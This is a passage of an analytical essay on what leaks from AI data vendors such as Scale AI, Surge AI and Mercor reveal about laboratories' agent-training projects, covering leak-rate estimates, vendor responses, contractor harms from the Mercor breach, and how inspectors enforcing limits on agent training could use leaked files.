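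If h is 1, only 27 of the 200 stay silent, and the share falls to 27/827, or about 3%. The table gives some values in between.

| Useful leaks a year (h) | Chance of at least one in two years | Belief after two silent years, starting from 20% | Silent years needed to halve the belief to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 19% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 17% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 12% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 86% | 3% | 0.8 |

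The absence of leaks is evidence against a project's existence only if the project would probably have leaked. People who argue that a secret can't exist because "someone would have talked" often don't check whether a leak was likely.

Silence is even harder to interpret when h is unknown. If h is equally likely to be 0.03 or 1, two silent years lower the belief from 20% to 12%, but two more lower it only to 10%. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely h is to be low, so each further year is less informative.

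The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but vendor leaks are not. One open folder can expose a whole project, and a story in one outlet may prompt reporters at another to look for similar files. Suppose h is 1, but useful leaks come in groups of five that reporters publish together. A group then appears every five years on average, and a project has a 67% chance of going two years without one. Two years of silence would therefore lower the belief to 14% instead of 3%.

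### What a leak should change

A leak can also point to a project that doesn't exist, because readers might attribute a file to the wrong client or mistake a vendor's own product for a client's order. Suppose a laboratory with no agentic project has a 0.5% chance of such a false alarm over the two years. Among the 1,000 laboratories, about 12 of the 200 with a project will have a useful leak, and 4 of the 800 without one will have a false alarm. A leak therefore raises the probability that a laboratory has an agentic project from 20% to about 74%.

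That is a much bigger change than silence produced, but it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is no better known than h. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, there would be 16 false alarms, and the leak would raise the belief only to 42%. The change also depends on how plausible the project was beforehand. If the starting belief were 2%, a leak with the original 0.5% false-alarm rate would raise it to 19%, so the leak would still probably be wrong. An unexpected leak therefore needs more checking than one that fits what most people already suspected.

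### Grimes's estimate of how long secrets last

Researchers have tried to estimate a rate like h for other kinds of secrets. In the journal PLOS ONE, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a large group could hide something, in order to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He takes *p* to be the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose, and *N* to be the number of people who know it. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

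L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the formula for a useful leak with φ in place of h, but Grimes derives the rate from the number of people who know the secret and assumes that any leak would expose it. In the vendor model's terms, he sets both *q* and *r* to 1.

He estimated *p* from three secrets that did come out. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it happened, and solved the formula for *p*:

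| Secret | People involved, as Grimes counts them | Years until exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

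The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. For a vendor project with 5,000 contractors, the lowest estimate gives a 4% chance of exposure in two years, and the highest gives 76%. For a project with 300 contractors, the range is 0.2% to 13%. Grimes used the lowest estimate in his main calculations to be generous to the conspirators. That makes sense for showing that even very discreet people couldn't hide a fake moon landing, but a deliberately low estimate isn't a best guess for other secrets.

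The formula has two problems, and Grimes fixed the one that affects groups whose size changes. The original version multiplied the current rate by the whole elapsed time, as if the group had always had its current size. For a group that starts with 5,000 people and halves every ten years, the calculated chance that the secret was already out peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that an exposed secret cannot become secret again, and confirmed the error with a computer simulation. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol remarked that the statistician David Cox had published models with time-varying probabilities in 1972, in a paper that had been cited over 40,000 times.

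On March 1, 2016, Grimes's *Correction* replaced tφ with the integral of φ(t) over time, which adds up the risk from each moment using the number of people involved then. In the example, the corrected chance keeps rising toward about 30%. Grimes's main conclusions stand because they assumed a constant number of people. Robbins also thought the error made little difference to them, because Grimes's predicted times to exposure were too short for many of the people involved to die. Vendor projects need the corrected version because contractors join and leave all the time. Former contractors still remember what they worked on, and some still have the files' addresses, so the number of people who could leak a project can grow even when the workforce doesn't.

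The correction doesn't fix the other problem. The formula uses φ as the average number of leaks a year, but φ is the probability that at least one person talks in a year, so it can't exceed 1. As a result, even a secret shared by millions of people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes's figure for the 411,000 people NASA employed in 1965 is 3.68 years, and using N × p as the rate would reduce it to 1.8. The difference is negligible when leaks are rare, but for 5,000 contractors and the highest *p*, the chance of exposure over two years rises from 76% to 91%.

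### Why exposed secrets give a biased rate

Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his algebra. The three secrets Grimes studied all came out, and nobody can list the secrets that didn't. The Correspondent calls this selection bias, and *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes it a central objection.

Estimating the leak rate from only the projects that leaked can greatly overstate it. Suppose 100 secret projects each have a true rate of 0.05 leaks a year. After two years, about ten have leaked, after roughly one year on average. Someone who sees only those ten would count ten leaks in about ten project-years and estimate a rate of one a year, which is 20 times too high. Including the 90 projects that stayed secret brings the total to about 190 project-years and the estimate to about 0.05.

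Grimes concedes that his sample may make *p* too high, but argues that his other choices lower it by more. He counted the whole staff of the NSA, though far fewer people would have known about PRISM. Robbins mocks this choice and suggests that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a *p* about 100 times higher. The two errors push *p* in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger. With only three cases, luck could also account for much of the result.

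Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little came of it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Edward Snowden did. Hagen thinks Snowden differed from them because he provided proof. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in scientific journals. A group including public health service employee Bill Jenkins sent an editorial condemning the study to The New York Times and The Washington Post, but got no response.

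These cases support having separate factors for *q* and *r*. Strangers could read about the Tuskegee study for years before it became news, a little like a file behind an open link. Klein's allegation reached the news but didn't settle the matter, just as a published file may not show whether a project trained agents. A vendor could have many exposures and still have an h close to zero.

Grimes's formula is therefore a poor source for the value of h. It is still a reason to look at how many people have seen a project's files, which the vendor knows and outsiders sometimes learn. That number probably matters less for leaks through open links than for leaks from contractors who talk, because a stranger can find an open link without having worked on the project.

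### How old the files were

Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that a secret may only need to last until its keepers have achieved their purpose. A laboratory that wants to hide a training method from competitors has largely succeeded if the files leak after it releases its next model. The disclosure lag, the time between the training work and when the public learns of it, therefore matters almost as much as whether a leak occurs.

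Inc. described Surge AI's safety guidance 364 days after Surge last updated it. That lag is a rough figure, because contractors may have started working under those rules years earlier or kept using them after the last update.

Scale AI's files about Bard were probably at least 16 months old when Rollet reported on them on June 13, 2025. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the chatbot's new name on February 8, 2024, and this estimate assumes that the vendor's staff stopped using the old name when Google did. The files were at most about 29 months old, because Google launched Bard in 2023.

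The lag can be much shorter when people talk to reporters. In July 2023, two months after Google opened Bard to 180 countries and territories, Fortune (2023) published accounts from contractors who were helping to train it. Google replied that it wasn't relying only on these raters to improve the AI. The public learned that people were rating Bard's answers almost two years before it learned the criteria in their manuals. More recently, reporters described Project Mercury and Project Lily while contractors were still working on them. They didn't establish when either project began, and the accounts of Surge's website list for Anthropic give no date for it, so we can't calculate a full lag for any of the three.

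A lag of a year or more matters more for agents than for a chatbot's tone, because agents have been improving quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The table shows how much longer the tasks become during a typical lag at these rates.

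| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 44 times |
| 4.2 months | 7 times | 14 times |
| 7 months | 3 times | 5 times |

For example, suppose a leaked guide shows that a laboratory was training an agent on tasks that take a person two hours. If the guide becomes public a year later and the doubling time is 4.2 months, the best agents by then can handle tasks that take a person about 14 hours. The guide would badly understate what the laboratory was trying to do by that time. This is an extrapolation, though, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to check for the most capable agents.

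Some information in a file ages more slowly. A year-old guide to an environment would still show that the laboratory had started training agents by the time the guide was written, and the laboratory has probably not stopped since. Information about the difficulty of the tasks and the scale of the work does go out of date.

The lag also shortens the period for which silence is evidence. Suppose h is 1, but reports always appear 16 months after the file was written. Two years without a report are then evidence about only the first eight months of work, and the belief falls from 20% to 11% instead of 3%. Silence is no evidence against a project that began within the last 16 months.

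### What the searches missed

Few newsrooms have looked for vendors' files, and nobody has searched systematically. Business Insider and Inc. found the open links that became news in 2025, and a handful of other outlets reported most of what contractors gave the press. So *q* depends heavily on reporters' interests and contacts. If Business Insider had assigned its reporters to something else that summer, the public might know almost nothing about Scale's files, even though the files would have been just as accessible.

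The files also came mainly from large vendors based in the United States, such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Large vendors have more files to expose and more contractors who might talk, and an American reporter can more easily find those contractors and read their files. A small vendor that makes environments for one laboratory might have 30 people, all of whom know each other, and never attract a reporter's attention. Chinese laboratories presumably buy data from Chinese vendors, but none of the published files came from one. A laboratory that builds its own environments wouldn't appear in vendor leaks.

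Leaks can misrepresent how a vendor's work is split between conversational and agentic projects, because one kind may leak more often than the other. Suppose a vendor has 50 projects of each kind, and that each conversational project has an average of 0.1 useful leaks a year while each agentic project has 0.01, because its environments run on a server instead of in a shared document. The vendor's projects would then average 5 conversational leaks and 0.5 agentic ones a year. Someone who treated the leaks as a fair sample would conclude that about 91% of the projects were conversational, when only half were.

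We can't infer the number of projects from the number of leaks either. One useful agentic leak a year could come from ten projects with h = 0.1 or from 100 projects with h = 0.01. To tell these apart, we would need a separate count of the projects, which only the vendors and their clients could provide.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method might in principle work for a vendor's open files. If one reporter found 20 files, another independently found 15, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The Inc. and Business Insider stories about Surge describe no file in common, so the formula can't produce a total. But two separate searches that turn up different files suggest that there were many more.

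The method requires complete lists of what each reporter found, and neither outlet has published one. It also requires independent searches, but links lead from one file to the next, so two reporters who started from the same address would find many of the same files. That overlap would make the estimate too low.

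## What vendors and clients change after an exposure

After a story about exposed files, the vendor usually closes the links the reporter used, but the story can also make further leaks more likely. Other reporters get an idea of where to look, and contractors learn the name of a reporter who will listen to them. If the client pauses its projects in response, the contractors who lose their work have less reason to stay quiet and often have a grievance. Lawsuits can also reveal more, because the parties may have to hand over documents, some of which end up in public court records.

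Closing open links after an exposure may do little to reduce leaks if the publicity makes contractors more likely to talk. As an invented example, suppose reporters learn about a vendor's projects an average of 0.12 times a year through open links and 0.09 times through contractors, or 0.21 times in all. If the vendor closes every link, the total falls to 0.09. If the publicity also makes contractors twice as likely to talk, the total rises to 0.18, only 14% below the starting point. Nobody knows how strongly publicity affects contractors.

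### What Scale AI and Mercor changed

After the June 2025 story about its Google Docs, Scale AI said it had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents from Scale-managed systems", as Ticong reports. This is stronger than telling staff to be careful, because a project manager in a hurry can no longer make a file public. It doesn't affect copies that contractors have already saved, or files in accounts that Scale doesn't manage. The statement also leaves open whether Scale closed every public link its staff had already created.

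Surge AI took its files offline when reporters asked about them. In its replies to Inc. and Business Insider, it mentioned no comparable ban on public links.

Mercor (2026) announced on June 25 that it had secured its systems and completed its investigation of the March theft. According to the security news site teiss, Mercor worked with Google's security firm Mandiant and gave each customer the relevant findings. The company said the breach had limited impact on customer data because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. This wording implies that some customers lost data, but Mercor hasn't publicly identified them.

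When contractors sign in to a client's platform, the client can keep the prompts and ratings on its own computers. The vendor may still hold the instruction guide, the Slack channel, and screenshots taken by monitoring software meant to protect the client's secrets. In Bindley (2026), *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, contractors allege that the breach exposed screenshots of their computers. If they are right, a screenshot taken during a task could show the client's prompt, even though the vendor never received the file.

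It isn't publicly clear whether any vendor has changed its codenames or monitoring because of a leak. OpenAI's projects still had codenames in 2026, and reporters still learned what they stood for. Mercor was already monitoring contractors' computers before the theft. The agencies that audited OpenAI's contractors in 2026 were looking for people who used AI to do the work, not for leaks.

### Which clients left, and why

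Some clients were already leaving Scale when the story about its open files appeared. OpenAI had been phasing out its work with Scale for months, according to Ticong's article of June 25, 2025, so the phase-out began before Meta bought its stake earlier that month. Reuters reported that Google and Microsoft were also backing away, though neither had confirmed it. Both had reason to, since Meta now owned 49% of a company that could see what they ordered.

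The leak may have persuaded an undecided client, but none of these reports gives it as a reason. According to Scale, all three were still clients that September, so some may only have ordered less.

Meta's pause at Mercor is easier to attribute to the breach, because it came days later and no rival had just bought a share of Mercor. A Meta spokesman later confirmed to Bindley that Meta had paused the work and was investigating. Stopping may have been easier for Meta than for OpenAI, which kept its projects going, because Meta owned nearly half of another large vendor.

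There is no public confirmation that the pause has ended. The evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that it hadn't:

- The headline of an article by Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, published in July, describes the breach as having "cost it Meta".
- The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* names five top customers that Mercor listed for potential investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

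It is unclear whether Meta has resumed work with Mercor. Meta's absence from a list of top customers doesn't rule out a smaller project. Sacra's profile of Mercor has revenue figures up to October and still mentions the pause, but that passage is probably old, because the profile also lists only five lawsuits over the breach and there were at least seven by late April. Mercor's chief executive claims the company has served every frontier lab, but the claim covers two years, so it could refer to work Meta ordered before the breach.

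Losing Meta did little visible damage to Mercor. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, and according to NDTV, Mercor says it more than doubled its customers in a year, to over 100. It might have grown faster with Meta, but a vendor that grows this quickly after a breach has less commercial reason to make its files harder to use. Clients may have more influence if they each insist on keeping sensitive files on their own systems.

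### Whether closing a source stops the leaks

If exposure closed the source, a vendor that had leaked once would leak less afterwards, and outsiders would gradually lose their view of the work. The main cases give only partial support for this:

| Exposure | Response | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's open files, June 2025 | Scale disabled public sharing from its systems | In August 2025, contractors for Meta, including some from Scale's Outlier platform, described their work to Business Insider |
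| Surge AI's safety guidance, July 2025 | Surge took the file offline | Eight days later, Business Insider reported on Surge's files for Anthropic |
| Mercor theft, March 2026 | Mercor secured its systems and Meta paused its work | WIRED described Meta's Project Chordus in April, and ChinaTalk reported a sale to Alibaba in November |

The contractors who talked about Meta's projects in Fortune's account had read the users' conversations and could describe them from memory without an open link, so Scale's ban had no effect on what its contractors knew.

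Reporters also continued to receive documents from vendors that hadn't had a publicized leak. WIRED described OpenAI's work with Handshake AI in January 2026, and Cox described Project Lily in September. None of the disclosures in 2026 clearly came from an open link. Vendors may have learned from the exposures at Scale and Surge, or reporters may have stopped looking for links because contractors were giving them better stories.

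Documents can also move between vendors when staff change jobs or bring a customer with them. Sacra reports that Scale sued Mercor, alleging that Mercor misappropriated documents about Scale's customer strategy. Scale later dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claim again. The dismissal doesn't establish whether Mercor had the documents or used them.

These cases support the conclusion that closing one route doesn't close the others, but they aren't enough to determine whether leaks became less frequent overall. Suppose Scale averaged one open-link leak a year before its ban and had none in the 18 months afterwards. Even if the ban had no effect, Scale would have a 22% chance of going 18 months without such a leak. So having no open-link leaks since June 2025 would be only moderate evidence that the ban works.

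The industry was also growing quickly during this period. More contractors meant more people who could talk, and a more valuable industry attracted more reporters and thieves. A vendor could have protected each file better and still had more leaks than before.

### Concealment and planted files

Vendors mostly responded to these leaks by restricting access to their files. A laboratory that expected outsiders to use the files as evidence against it would also have reason to control what goes into them.

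The simplest way to limit leaks from vendors is to keep sensitive work away from them. A laboratory could buy ratings of chatbot answers from a vendor but have its own engineers build the software in which agents practice. Its employees could still leak, but fewer people would know about the work, and they would have better jobs to lose. Internal projects can also expose data. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), Meta began collecting detailed data on workplace activity in April 2026 to improve its AI, and paused the program in June after employee data became visible across the company.

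A laboratory could also split a project into parts that look harmless. For example, a laboratory building an agent to process insurance claims could pay one vendor for polite letters to policyholders, a second for questions and answers about what a policy covers, and a third for rubrics that check the arithmetic in a payout. Each vendor's guide would describe conversational training. The laboratory would then combine the work in its own copy of an insurer's software, without anyone at the three vendors seeing the agent.

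Splitting the work this way would make the data worse, because no contractor could notice that a letter promises a payment the policy excludes. It would also cost more to manage. But contractors are used to seeing only part of a project. A reader with one of the three guides couldn't tell deliberate splitting from the usual secrecy, or from a client that wanted better letters.

Planting a false file would be more aggressive. A laboratory might leave a guide behind an open link so that a competitor wastes money on the method it describes, or so that an inspector believes the laboratory trains only chatbots. Writing a fake guide is easy, but it is much harder to fake what normally surrounds a real one, such as months of edits, a busy Slack channel and contractors who remember doing the tasks. A reporter who independently found several contractors would have a good chance of discovering the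 deception.

A more practical deception would use real files. A vendor could leave a genuine chatbot project open and lock the agentic ones. Everything a reporter read would be true, and the contractors would confirm it, but the files would give a misleading picture of the vendor's work.

None of the vendor leaks described here is known to have been planted, and none of the outlets that reported the Scale, Surge and Mercor exposures suggested that one was. That is limited reassurance, since a successful plant would look like an ordinary leak. Leaked files are generally more credible when they harm the company that exposed them than when they make it look careful, and some of the 2025 files seem unlikely to be plants for this reason. Scale had nothing to gain by publishing a list of "Good and Bad Folks" with their email addresses, and the story embarrassed it two weeks after Meta's investment.

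That reasoning gets weaker once laboratories expect outsiders to draw conclusions from leaked guides. In 2025, a vendor had little reason to think that anyone would use its instruction guides to judge whether a client was training agents. If a regulator announced that it would do so, the next leaked guide would need more checking than the last one, even if the two looked identical.

### What contractors lost

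These exposures have harmed contractors more directly than the laboratories. Scale exposed contractors' email addresses and ratings and, according to Ticong, let strangers edit some of the files, so someone could have changed a contractor's rating without the contractor knowing the rating existed.

The Mercor theft involved data that is harder to replace. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, lists recorded interviews and facial biometric data among the information Mercor held. Contractors can't change their faces the way they can change a password, and a long video of someone answering questions could help a criminal impersonate that person.

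Mercor told contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30. It offered them free credit monitoring. Mercor had emailed contractors about the incident in early April, but this fuller notice came 87 days after the access ended.

Mercor told teiss that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraud. The lawsuits allege that more than 40,000 people were affected. Both could be right, because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. But most people in Mercor's network have never worked for it. According to Sacra, Mercor has hired over 100,000 contractors, so if all 40,000 were among them, the breach would have affected up to 40% of its contractors.

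Lisa Gill, who lives in Hawaii, sued Mercor in federal court in California on April 1, according to The Next Web. She alleges that Mercor relied on LiteLLM, the tampered software library, without monitoring it well enough. She dates the intrusion to March 27, three days after the start date in Mercor's notice. According to compliancehub.wiki, a website whose reliability is hard to judge, a Texas suit also names Delve Technologies and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. If that is accurate, the court may have to decide how to divide responsibility between the library's publisher and a company that used it.

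By April 23 there were at least seven proposed class actions, lawsuits in which a few people seek a court's approval to represent everyone in the same position. The claims go beyond the theft. Bindley reports allegations that Mercor shared contractor monitoring data with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Those claims could succeed even if Mercor's security was adequate, and they could bring more of its project files into court.

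Futurism, citing New York Magazine, mentions three class actions from before the breach over Mercor's use of independent contractors. These are separate from the breach suits, although some people may belong to both groups.

Mercor called the breach claims "speculative" and said it looked forward to presenting the facts in court. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that the company also said it complies with all relevant laws. Mercor's finding of no evidence of fraud may help its defense, because people whose stolen data hasn't been used can find it harder to prove a loss.

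The detailed reports of the suits date from April 2026 and describe allegations, not rulings. It is unclear whether a court has since combined the cases, dismissed any of them or approved a settlement.

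## Leaks as evidence in checking limits on agent training

A body enforcing a limit on agentic training could rarely prove a violation from a leaked project file alone, but it could use the file to decide which laboratory to question and what to look for there. Published proposals for checking AI agreements already rely on insiders who disclose information, although they focus more on laboratories' own staff than on vendors' contractors.

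### Human sources in the published proposals

Most of the checks in these proposals concern computing power. Inspectors would count chips, measure electricity and find out what large data centers are running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. A country could use five of them without the suspect's permission, and of those five, only whistleblowing depends on a person deciding to talk. The paper includes contractors among potential whistleblowers.

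They argue that insiders can reveal what nobody could detect from outside. This matters for a limit on agents because a data center training an agent looks the same from a satellite as one training a chatbot. But they also expect violators to keep their organizations small and secretive, and perhaps to stop employees from reaching the verifier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each meant to work even if the others fail. Three use chips or devices attached to them. The other three use whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence services, and depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. To show how large the groups are, the paper counts the people credited in the papers on well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These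 counts probably leave out suppliers' staff. One Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000 people in its Slack, so contractors may greatly outnumber a model's credited developers, though each contractor knows much less.

Baker and colleagues think governments could quickly set up the human layers of verification, which need no new technology. They call the reliability of these layers unclear because a state could confine a violation to a few loyal people under surveillance, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible in under a year. It pairs them with offers of asylum and with reporting channels that intense state surveillance can't block.

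A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run their own checks, building on their intelligence services. A joint technical body would give both governments all the information it receives. Taken literally, this rule would give the Chinese government a Chinese engineer's report to the body about a Chinese laboratory, so whistleblower reports would need an exception.

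An accidental leak, such as Scale AI's open files, fits best under what Baker and colleagues call open-source intelligence, which includes news reports and social media posts. They list it among 15 supplementary mechanisms that are too narrow or too easy to evade to complete a check. If a contractor took the same guide to an inspector, it would come through one of the six main layers. The inspector could then question the contractor, which is impossible when a reporter finds the file through a link.

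### Following up the Alibaba report

Suppose the United States and China had banned the training of autonomous general agents and set up an inspectorate, which then read in ChinaTalk that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. No such ban exists, and buying environments would not by itself have broken one.

The inspectorate would first have to authenticate the data behind ChinaTalk's report. ChinaTalk might refuse to hand over the data, to protect its source, but it could supply a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If a file in Mercor's records has the same hash, ChinaTalk has an exact copy. This fails for a screenshot, so the inspectorate would then have to compare details such as dates and amounts with Mercor's accounts. Mercor is based in San Francisco, so an American authority could order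 it to cooperate much more easily than it could order Alibaba to.

Stolen files need more careful checks. A thief with thousands of real Slack messages could add one invented order, and the real messages would make it look genuine. The inspectorate would therefore have to authenticate each file it relied on.

The next step is to find a second source, which helps only if it is independent of the first. In an earlier invented example, a leak raised the probability that a laboratory was training agents from 20% to about 74%. A second, independent leak of the same strength would raise it to about 97%. If both leaks came from the same person, it would stay at about 74%. The messages Forbes reported between Mercor and an Alibaba employee may have the same origin as ChinaTalk's data, whereas a bank's record of the payment would not. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments track purchases of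 AI hardware, and governments could also track payments to data-labeling vendors.

Contractors would be poor witnesses to the sale because vendors hide the client's name from them. If the environments were off the shelf, there may have been no buyer yet when the contractors wrote the tasks. They could still describe the tasks, which would help with classification.

The inspectorate would then ask Alibaba for an explanation, preferably after securing Mercor's records, because the question would warn Alibaba and give it time to delete files. American officials followed this order when they investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gave customers access to Nvidia chips. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang*, they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June.

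Inspectors could check each of Alibaba's likely answers:

| Alibaba's answer | What inspectors should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| It never bought the environments | No payment to Mercor and no copy of the files |
| It received only a sample | A few tasks and no later order |
| It used them only to test models | A few thousand attempts, with no scores used to adjust a model |
| It trained a model that only repairs code | Training tasks from programming and nothing else |

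The number of attempts is a useful clue to whether a model is being trained or tested, because training needs many more. The settings in Mercor's published guide produced about 31,000 attempts in each pass through the data, whereas testing a model five times on 480 tasks takes 2,400.

The wording of the question matters too. In their replies to earlier stories, Google and Anthropic each denied one specific thing and left others open. If the inspectorate asked only about Mercor, Alibaba could truthfully say no and still be training agents on another vendor's environments. A better question would be whether Alibaba had adjusted any model using scores from tasks in which the model acted in software. If Alibaba refused to answer, the inspectorate could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, which Baker and colleagues note is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. Alternatively, the agreement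 could make refusal itself a breach.

### Choosing where to inspect

The inspectorate might next visit Alibaba. Wasil and colleagues describe challenge inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out at short notice when someone suspects a violation. At an AI laboratory, inspectors could interview staff, read training records and review code.

A leak would tell inspectors where to start. Suppose Alibaba ran 400 training jobs in a year, one of them broke a limit on agent training, and inspectors had time to examine 20. If they chose at random, they would have a 5% chance of finding it. If leaked Mercor records showed that the company delivered coding tasks to Alibaba in March, perhaps only 15 jobs would fit, and the inspectors could examine them all. Mercor could also give them the environments' file names to search for.

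Even a leak that is probably wrong can justify a visit. In another of the earlier examples, a leak raised the probability of a violation from 2% to only 19%. Inspectors would still be more than nine times as likely to find a violation at that laboratory as at one that no leak had mentioned.

However, an AI agreement would presumably limit the number of inspections, as the New START nuclear treaty did by allowing 18 a year. A competitor could plant a file to use up an inspection or to get inspectors into a rival's offices. This is another reason to authenticate a file and look for a second source before acting on it.

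Developers could also evade inspectors by completing their work in an organization that isn't registered as an AI developer, as Wasil and colleagues foresee. Vendors can do this work. Mercor trained a version of Qwen itself, so it could in principle train an agent for a client and deliver the finished model. An inspection limited to the client would find no training job.

Even very detailed sales records can fail to show who used what was sold. Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, which covered $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reports that some of the largest transactions involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and that one entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. According to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*,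 the documents don't identify who ultimately used the computing power. ChinaTalk published much less about Mercor's sale.

Washington blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, out of concern that someone might divert the equipment to unauthorized users. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex. A government can restrict trade because of a risk, but finding that a laboratory broke an agreement would require evidence of the training itself.

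### Legal protection for contractors who report

A contractor who suspects a violation has little protection under California's main AI safety law, SB 53, signed in September 2025. Its whistleblower rules cover a developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who writes rubrics for a vendor doesn't work for the developer or do that kind of job. An older California law forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting any violation of law to the government, but it doesn't generally cover independent contractors. If the class actions over Mercor's use of contractors established that they were employees, the older law would protect them.

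The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, covered independent contractors as well as employees. The European Union's general whistleblower law covers self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report infringements of the Act.

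In the United States, a 2016 trade-secrets law limits the effect of vendors' confidentiality agreements. A person, including a contractor, is not liable under trade-secrets law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to reporters, such as those that revealed Project Lily and Project Mercury to the public, and it probably wouldn't cover a report to an international inspectorate unless Congress extended it. It also wouldn't protect a contractor who reported ordinary agentic training today, because no law prohibits such training.

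Contractors also need to recognize a violation, which is difficult if they don't know who the client is. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers let laboratory employees privately read what their employer has declared and ask whether it matches what they know. This method could be adapted to vendors. Suppose a laboratory had declared that it bought only conversational data from a certain vendor. An inspector who knew from the contract which codename belonged to that laboratory could ask the project's contractors whether they had ever written tasks for a model to perform in a copy of a sales program. The contractors could answer without learning the client's name.

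Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case that Wasil and colleagues cite, three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after the company settled for $415 million. Even a small fraction of that would tempt a contractor earning $50 an hour, but it might also tempt people to make false accusations. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only for allegations that others can confirm.

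### Using stolen files

Courts in at least two countries have let officials use material that someone else took unlawfully. In 1921, the US Supreme Court, in *Burdeau v. McDowell*, let prosecutors keep papers that private parties had taken from a man's office and safe, because no government official had taken part. In 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a search based on bank data that an informant had taken in Liechtenstein and sold to the German intelligence service. The German case is closer to what an inspectorate would want, because the stolen data served as grounds for a search. If inspectors found training logs in such a search of a laboratory, they could rely on the logs instead of the stolen file.

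These rulings bind only the courts of those countries, and an AI agreement could set a different rule. There are good reasons to forbid paying for stolen files. If an inspectorate bought a copy of the Mercor data, for example, other gangs would have a reason to attack vendors. The files may also contain contractors' Social Security numbers and interview videos, which someone should remove before any inspector reads the files.

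A harder case is a government that steals the files itself. Baker and colleagues include hacking among the intelligence activities a country might use to check on others. They would leave this to national governments, because an international agency with authority to spy would expose its members to new risks. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate could likewise receive a stolen project file from a government. But a vendor's files also contain commercial secrets, and laboratories would be less willing to admit inspectors if the inspectorate's members were stealing from their suppliers.

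### Whether the risk of a leak deters

Leaks may deter laboratories from breaking limits on training even if few of them lead to an inspection. A laboratory can discipline its own staff, but it can't be sure that every vendor will restrict its shared links, keep its contractors quiet and avoid tampered software. It doesn't know the odds of a leak, but if the penalty is large, even a small chance of exposure may be enough to make it comply with the limits.

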